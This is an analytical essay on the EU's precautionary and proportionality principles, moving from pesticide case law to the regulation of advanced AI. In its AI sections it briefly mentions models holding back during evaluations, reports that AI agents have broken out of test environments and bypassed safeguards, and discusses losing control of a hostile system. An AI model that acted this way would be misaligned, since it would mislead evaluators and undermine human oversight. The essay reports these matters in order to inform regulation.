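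Bayer and Syngenta also argued that the restrictions could harm bees, because farmers would turn to older pesticides that need higher doses. The court agreed that some farmers would do so, but the manufacturers' study dealt mainly with economic losses and did not examine the effect on bees. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses for years without reporting harm to the environment, and member states could authorise a banned product for up to 120 days if farmers had no alternative. Syngenta objected that nobody had looked for harm in those four countries, but the court held that the Commission could rely on the lack of reports. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since the Commission had done no study of its own.

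Syngenta also complained of inconsistency, because the Commission had approved another insecticide, chlorantraniliprole, without applying EFSA's new approach to bees. The court rejected this complaint because the Commission had assessed that substance under the older legislation, as its manufacturer had applied earlier. The court also described the Communication's passage on consistency as "very general, even vague" and found that it largely overlapped with non-discrimination. A company is therefore unlikely to win on consistency unless it can show a pattern of unequal treatment.

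The manufacturers wanted time to fill the gaps in the data, which would have taken at least one or two years. The court held that the Commission could restrict the substances first, and noted that the Commission had undertaken to start reviewing new evidence within two years. New evidence can also lead to stricter measures. Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions* reports that in April 2018 national experts backed a Commission proposal to extend the restrictions to all field crops, exempting only permanent greenhouses.

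The Court of Justice had already accepted a limited and temporary approval in *Gowan* (C-77/09, 2010). Regulators suspected that the fungicide fenarimol disrupted hormones, but scientists were still developing tests for such effects. The EU approved it for only 18 months and for a restricted list of uses, although approvals could last up to ten years. The Court found that this neither misapplied the precautionary principle nor breached proportionality.

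### Fipronil and the duty to compare

Three months after it restricted the neonicotinoids, the Commission limited BASF's insecticide fipronil to greenhouse crops and the seeds of a few vegetables, such as leeks and onions. The General Court of the European Union annulled these limits because the Commission had not weighed the consequences of acting against those of not acting, according to the court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018). The court treated this omission as a breach of the precautionary principle itself. A ban on selling and sowing treated seeds survived only because BASF did not sell such seeds and so could not challenge it. The annulment had little practical effect, since BASF had decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment, according to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*.

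The neonicotinoid restrictions survived because the Commission could show that it had made the comparison, though not a thorough one. The main evidence was an internal note to the commissioner dated 21 January 2013. In an annex, officials listed the main results of an economic study that the manufacturers had commissioned, and acknowledged that they had no complete overview of alternative products. They also mentioned calls for a total ban. Bayer complained on appeal that four bullet points summarising an industry study could not count as an impact assessment.

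The General Court had found the note sufficient. The Communication requires an examination of benefits and costs but does not prescribe its form, so the Commission did not have to write a formal report. It also did not have to produce precise figures, because these would depend on unknown quantities whenever precaution applies. It was enough that the Commission had "in fact acquainted itself with the effects" of acting and of not acting, and had taken them into account. The table in the invented example would easily meet this standard, but an authority that records no comparison at all runs a serious risk of losing in court.

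In both cases the General Court held the Commission to the guidelines in its own Communication, even though they are not legislation. On appeal, the Court of Justice relied on the Pesticides Regulation instead. The regulation lets the Commission either withdraw an approval or amend it, and the Court read this choice as building proportionality into the procedure. But it found that the regulation required only a risk assessment and prescribed no method for checking proportionality. The Court did not decide whether there was a separate duty to compare acting with not acting, because the Commission had made the comparison anyway. The appeal did not concern the fipronil judgment or overturn it, but it makes a similar challenge less certain to succeed today.

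The Commission has since set itself a higher standard. Its 2017 Better Regulation Toolbox calls for a proportionate impact assessment for every decision that invokes the precautionary principle, as Bozzini and Stokes (2018) note in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*. In their view, the Toolbox interprets the Communication as requiring a formal assessment, whereas the court accepted a general balancing of the issues. A company challenging a later measure could cite the Toolbox, but it too is only guidance.

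### Whether practice follows the guidelines

Judgments cover only the measures that somebody challenged. For a wider sample, Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, chose 15 pieces of legislation and judicial decisions on the environment, health and consumer safety from the EU's legal database. They compared the severity of the possible harm, the standard of evidence, and the action taken, including any provision for review. They also used a scale from weak to strong precaution, on which the Communication falls in the middle because it allows bans only as a last resort.

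The study of 15 cases found that legislation did not follow the Communication consistently. Court decisions were more consistent and required plausible evidence of a hazard before authorities could invoke precaution. The study also found that the levels of uncertainty and hazard severity needed to justify precaution are poorly defined. The cases were chosen to explore different uses of the principle, not at random, so the study cannot show how often EU measures depart from the guidelines. The difference between legislation and judgments is still plausible, because judges must explain their decisions by reference to earlier cases, while legislators can agree on a text without agreeing on the reasons for it.

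Garnett and Parsons also cite a study of 88 alleged false alarms, cases in which critics said that authorities had taken precautions against a harmless product or activity. The study concluded that all but four involved either a real risk or one that scientists had not yet settled. This suggests that authorities seldom act against a risk that turns out not to exist. But a measure against a real risk can still be disproportionate, and the finding does not show whether milder measures would have worked.

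### Challenges to measures as too weak

Bayer, Syngenta and BASF all argued that the Commission had done too much. Environmental groups and some member states complain that measures are too lenient, but they have fewer legal arguments. Companies can invoke the three-part proportionality test, whereas EU law has no equally developed test for whether a measure is too lenient. The precautionary principle usually allows authorities to act without obliging them to, and this discretion makes both strict and lenient measures harder to challenge.

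Leonelli (2021) argues in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* that precaution can still restrict that discretion. EU institutions have wide discretion over risk because they must take account of uncertainty and ensure a high level of protection, and they should not use it to ignore either. In practice, Leonelli finds, the courts apply a "quantitative threshold", checking whether the evidence of a risk is strong enough to require action but not whether society should accept an uncertain risk. Leonelli considers this legally appropriate, because judges should not make that political choice, but thinks it misses the principle's main purpose.

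Sweden won such a case in 2007, when the court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. The legislation allowed approval only of substances expected to have no harmful effect on human health. The court held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about a substance's safety justified refusal in principle. The Commission could approve a substance with restrictions on its use only if these would make it safe beyond reasonable doubt. Sweden could therefore rely on a strict legal criterion and did not have to persuade the judges that the risk was unacceptable. France lost a similar challenge in 2011, when it objected to the relaxation of rules on BSE-like diseases in sheep and goats.

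Challenging the legislation itself is harder still. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-616/17* (2019), known as *Blaise*, the French activists who had damaged glyphosate weedkillers argued that the Pesticides Regulation was too weak. The French criminal court trying them had doubts about the treatment of products that combine several substances, the reliability of manufacturers' own studies, public access to the evidence and the tests for long-term toxicity. The Court of Justice asked only whether the legislature had made a manifest error, and found none. As ClientEarth's *Environmental activists access EU court by breaking the law* explains, the Court assessed the regulation by its general characteristics, so flaws in the approval of glyphosate could not make the regulation invalid.

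Paulini criticises the Court for considering only whether the procedure was adequate in general and neglecting how authorities carry it out. If the regulation requires proper tests but the authorities accept poor ones, the regulation remains valid. Leonelli accepts that the Court could not have settled such problems in a case about the regulation's validity, and concludes that legislators and risk managers have to deal with them. Opponents of a particular pesticide can instead challenge the decision that keeps it on the market. For example, an environmental group asked the Commission to review its extension of the approval of the fungicide boscalid. When the Commission refused, the group took the matter to the General Court of the European Union (*Pollinis France v Commission*, 2025).

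## Applying the two principles to advanced AI

The developer of an advanced AI model does not need approval before selling it in the EU, whereas a pesticide cannot be sold until the authorities have approved its active substance. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, the developer assesses and reduces the model's risks itself, supervised by the Commission's AI Office. Precaution and proportionality therefore affect how much testing the authorities may demand, as well as what they may forbid.

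The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, apply to the most capable ones, called models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk, because an advanced model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no such risk. Since August 2025, providers of models with systemic risk have had to evaluate them for such risks.

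### The two principles in EU AI law

The AI Act names proportionality in Recital 176 as a limit on the EU legislature, under which the regulation goes no further than its objective requires. Article 56 also applies proportionality to providers, whose work on systemic risks should be proportionate to those risks. In October 2020, the European Parliament had called for the precautionary principle to be "at the heart of any regulatory framework for AI", as Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023).

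Precaution can apply to AI even where the relevant provision does not mention precaution. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites *Artegodan*, a 2002 case on medicines, in which the Court of First Instance held that the principle protects health, consumer safety and the environment in every field of Community activity. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights and democracy. The legal basis for precaution is less clear for these, because that passage of *Artegodan* does not mention them.

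Both principles appear in the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts led its drafting for the Commission, and providers may choose to follow it to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with systemic risk. Under recital (c), the degree of scrutiny, especially the level of detail in documents and reports, should be proportionate to the risk at each stage of a model's life. Providers need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate.

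Recital (g) recognises the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where missing or poor data do not yet allow a complete assessment. It also says that providers should extrapolate from current rates of adoption and the current course of research and development when they identify systemic risks. A provider whose model cannot yet do something dangerous may therefore have to consider whether a later model will be able to. Under the Code, providers should also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

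Extrapolation is hard to reconcile with *Pfizer*, which forbids action on a purely hypothetical risk. A measured trend is evidence, but it may not continue, and a trend in capability does not establish that harm will follow. Recital (g) is easier to defend because it concerns only the identification of risks. A provider misled by a trend would carry out an unnecessary assessment but would not face an unnecessary ban.

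### How much testing is proportionate

The Code does not settle how much testing is enough for a given model. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose using the three-part proportionality test to decide. They apply the test to a demand for information, whereas in *Fedesa* it was applied to a ban on a product. The article draws on workshops that the AI Office convened. Both lead authors work there but write in a personal capacity.

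A model evaluation is suitable if it provides a minimum amount of information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues use four criteria:

- Realistic: the evaluation reflects the conditions in which people would use the model, including incomplete information and human involvement.
- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
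- Specific: it measures something relevant to the risk, such as an ability that a particular path to harm requires.
- Rigorous: it follows measurement science, so that its results are valid and reliable.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information at a lower burden. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusion, such as evaluators needing access to sensitive parts of the model. The evaluations that pass this test form a frontier on a graph of burden against effectiveness.

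The figures in this example are invented. A regulator compares four evaluations of the same risk, scores the information each provides from 0 to 100, and considers an evaluation suitable only if it scores at least 25.

| Evaluation | Burden | Information score | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening | €20,000 | 30 | Yes |
| Simulation A | €300,000 | 65 | Yes |
| Simulation B | €450,000 | 60 | No |
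| Large-scale test | €2 million | 80 | Yes |

All four are suitable, but simulation B is unnecessary because simulation A costs less and provides more information. The choice among the other three depends on balancing. Moving from screening to simulation A costs €280,000 for 35 points, or €8,000 a point. Moving to the large-scale test costs another €1.7 million for 15 points, or about €113,000 a point. Those last 15 points may be worth paying for if the model could cause mass casualties, but not if the worst likely outcome is minor fraud.

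Real evaluations do not produce a single score. One may be more realistic and another more reliable, and both have measurement errors. Someone must judge whether the differences matter for the particular risk, and Mougan and colleagues accept that this judgement is partly normative. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet developed reliable methods for comparing the information from different evaluations.

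In the balancing step, they ask whether the burden clearly outweighs the value of the information. The answer depends on the probability and severity of harm from the model, confidence in those estimates, and the provider's size and capacity. A constraint the provider imposed on itself, such as a tight release date, might count for less.

The recommended practice is to escalate testing in stages. Evaluators begin with cheap, unintrusive tests, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails, they may be able to stop there, because a model that fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. If it passes, or the result is unclear, they move to longer and more realistic tasks until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Similarly, under the Code, the results of "lighter-touch" evaluations can lead to a fuller assessment. Stopping after a failed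 screening is safe only if the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, since a model can also fail because it has poor tools or holds back during tests.

The article illustrates the method with three existing cybersecurity tests of rising cost and realism. The cheapest is a screening test: an AI model's failure is informative, but its success is only a weak sign of risk. All three tests are on the frontier because each provides a level of information that neither of the others can match at a lower burden. A regulator might require the cheapest test first and move to the others if signs of higher risk appear.

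Mougan and colleagues cite the Commission's Communication to explain when testing should stop. To reconcile proportionality with precaution, they give considerable weight to testing until confidence is adequate. A provider could not stop merely because the next test was expensive, although a manifestly excessive burden would still count against further testing. Precaution here supports collecting more evidence, rather than restricting a product as it did in the food cases.

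But testing, like the monitoring of insecticides, does not reduce a risk by itself. The Code partly solves the problem by requiring a full assessment before a provider places a model on the market. If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The method in *Science* helps with the assessment but does not determine which risks are unacceptable.

### Where the food and pesticide procedure fits poorly

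In food and pesticide law, legislators and the Commission decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code, each provider describes and justifies its own criteria for accepting systemic risk, including the risk tiers and the safeguards that each tier requires. This makes the circularity objection more serious, because a company that wants to release a model can choose criteria that the model meets. The company must notify the AI Office of its framework, so officials can at least compare its reasons with those of its competitors. As an example of commercial pressure on such choices, Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, in order to keep up with OpenAI.

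The same problem arises with high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes applications in recruitment, education and the courts. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) interprets the Act's risk classes as the result of two steps, in which legislators first weighed the possible harm against the purpose of the system and then weighed the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. For instance, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. Providers can take a system out of the high-risk category if they judge that it poses no significant risk. The Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk, so providers might choose one that gives a low result, which Gil Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking".

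A rule that forbids companies to weigh costs against safety may not stop them from doing so. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase taken from medical device law. When the Commission insisted that device manufacturers ignore costs in applying that phrase, some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard that excuses a company only from measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This standard combines the two principles fairly well because it considers costs but gives them less weight than safety.

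The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) also uses proportionality, among other principles, to interpret the Code's rules on how companies should divide responsibility for risk. Companies must assign four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This division can separate the people who take risks from those who check them, but all of them answer to the provider's management.

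The Communication's consistency principle depends on comparable cases, which are also harder to find for advanced AI than for insecticides. The AI Act defines its top category by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a new leading model has no well-studied equivalent. Regulators can compare it with earlier models, as the Council in *Alpharma* relied on work about similar antibiotics, but the comparison is weakest for new abilities, where the risk is most uncertain. Regulators can learn from medical devices and other safety-critical industries how to organise risk management, but not how likely an AI model is to cause harm.

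The training threshold of 10²⁵ operations could also come to cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years, most of them well behind the most advanced. Unless the Commission updates the threshold, providers of ordinary models will bear burdens meant for the most dangerous ones.

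The cost of an evaluation is easier to estimate than the cost of a restriction. A provider knows roughly what it pays for computing power and staff. Nobody can calculate what society loses when a general-purpose model is released six months late, because its benefits depend on uses people have not yet found. The fipronil judgment still suggests that an authority should at least compare acting with not acting. A short written comparison without precise figures might satisfy a court, but it would give policymakers little help with a close decision.

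Regulators who wait for evidence will also find it harder to reverse course on some AI models than on most pesticides. The Commission restricted neonicotinoids after years of use, and farmers stopped sowing treated seed. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. The closest precedent is antibiotic resistance, the risk at issue in *Pfizer*. Irreversibility supports more testing before a developer publishes the weights, and lighter requirements for a limited release that the developer can end. Delay also does irreversible harm if a model would have helped doctors save patients.

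### The argument about catastrophic risk

The precautionary principle is applied most broadly to the threat of human extinction from AI. Experts disagree about whether this threat exists, but few can rule it out, and people who lost control of a hostile and highly capable system would have no second chance. Druzin and colleagues therefore argue, partly from the Rio Declaration, that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They add that developers should show that their models are safe before selling them, since developers have most of the relevant information.

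The legal part of the argument is contestable. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice did not accept that a precautionary approach reverses the burden of proof, and Druzin and colleagues concede that this reversal lacks sufficient international support. In their favour, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in a 2011 opinion on seabed mining that states must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

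Whether the evidence meets even that threshold is also disputed. Druzin and colleagues rely largely on expert concern, including a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. A survey shows what informed people believe, but *Pfizer* was decided on evidence for each link in the causal chain. Some of that evidence now exists for AI. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents support rules on containment and monitoring, but they support a general ban much less because they do not establish the later links between an escaped agent and human extinction.

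Critics reply that precaution sacrifices large and certain benefits to avoid a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argued in 2022 that there was no consensus about existential risk and that regulators should wait until they know more. Systems that could do the most good may also be among the riskiest, because they operate in fields such as medicine, and precautions burden the people who would use them. The US think tank AEI (2024) made the more technical objection that risk frameworks based on precaution grew out of older "big data" systems and suit generative models badly. It argued that regulators should write rules for specific applications.

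The objection about benefits is strongest against measures that delay every use of a model because of one suspected danger, and weaker against a cheap screening test. Waiting for more knowledge helps only if the knowledge arrives before the harm. Rules for specific applications would burden harmless uses less, but they could miss a dangerous ability that people can use in many settings, including ones that no regulator has listed.

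Cass Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, offers a narrower version. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because regulation and inaction both create risks, and the principle would forbid both. But he accepted an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, under which regulators may insist on a large margin of safety if they choose the least costly means of achieving it. Sunstein keeps something close to the necessity test and relaxes the balancing test, much as EU judges do when health is at stake.

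Druzin and colleagues conclude that this principle would justify regulating AI. That follows if the worst case is catastrophic and its probability is unknown. But as evaluations improve, regulators may be able to estimate the probability of some AI risks, and ordinary balancing would then apply to those risks. The principle also gives no reason for strict rules on AI applications whose worst effects are serious but limited.

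### Policy in 2026

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act to simplify its implementation. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, it deferred the dates for high-risk systems, but it also added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers. The deferral gives companies more time to comply but delays protection for the people those rules are meant to protect.

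Outside the EU, some calls for precaution went further. In September 2026, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers had backed an appeal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow development of the most advanced models because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards. The appeal did not ask companies to prove safety first. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to that in November. Its list of ten gaps in regulation includes safety evidence before release, independent verification of companies' claims, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

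In a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommended a "proportionate, risk-based approach". Under this approach, lower-risk applications may advance faster, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. This resembles escalation, but the advisers apply it to the pace of deployment as well as the amount of testing.

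The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. In 2025, the experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter similarly supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Without enough specialists of its own, the AI Office would struggle to tell whether a provider had stopped testing too early.
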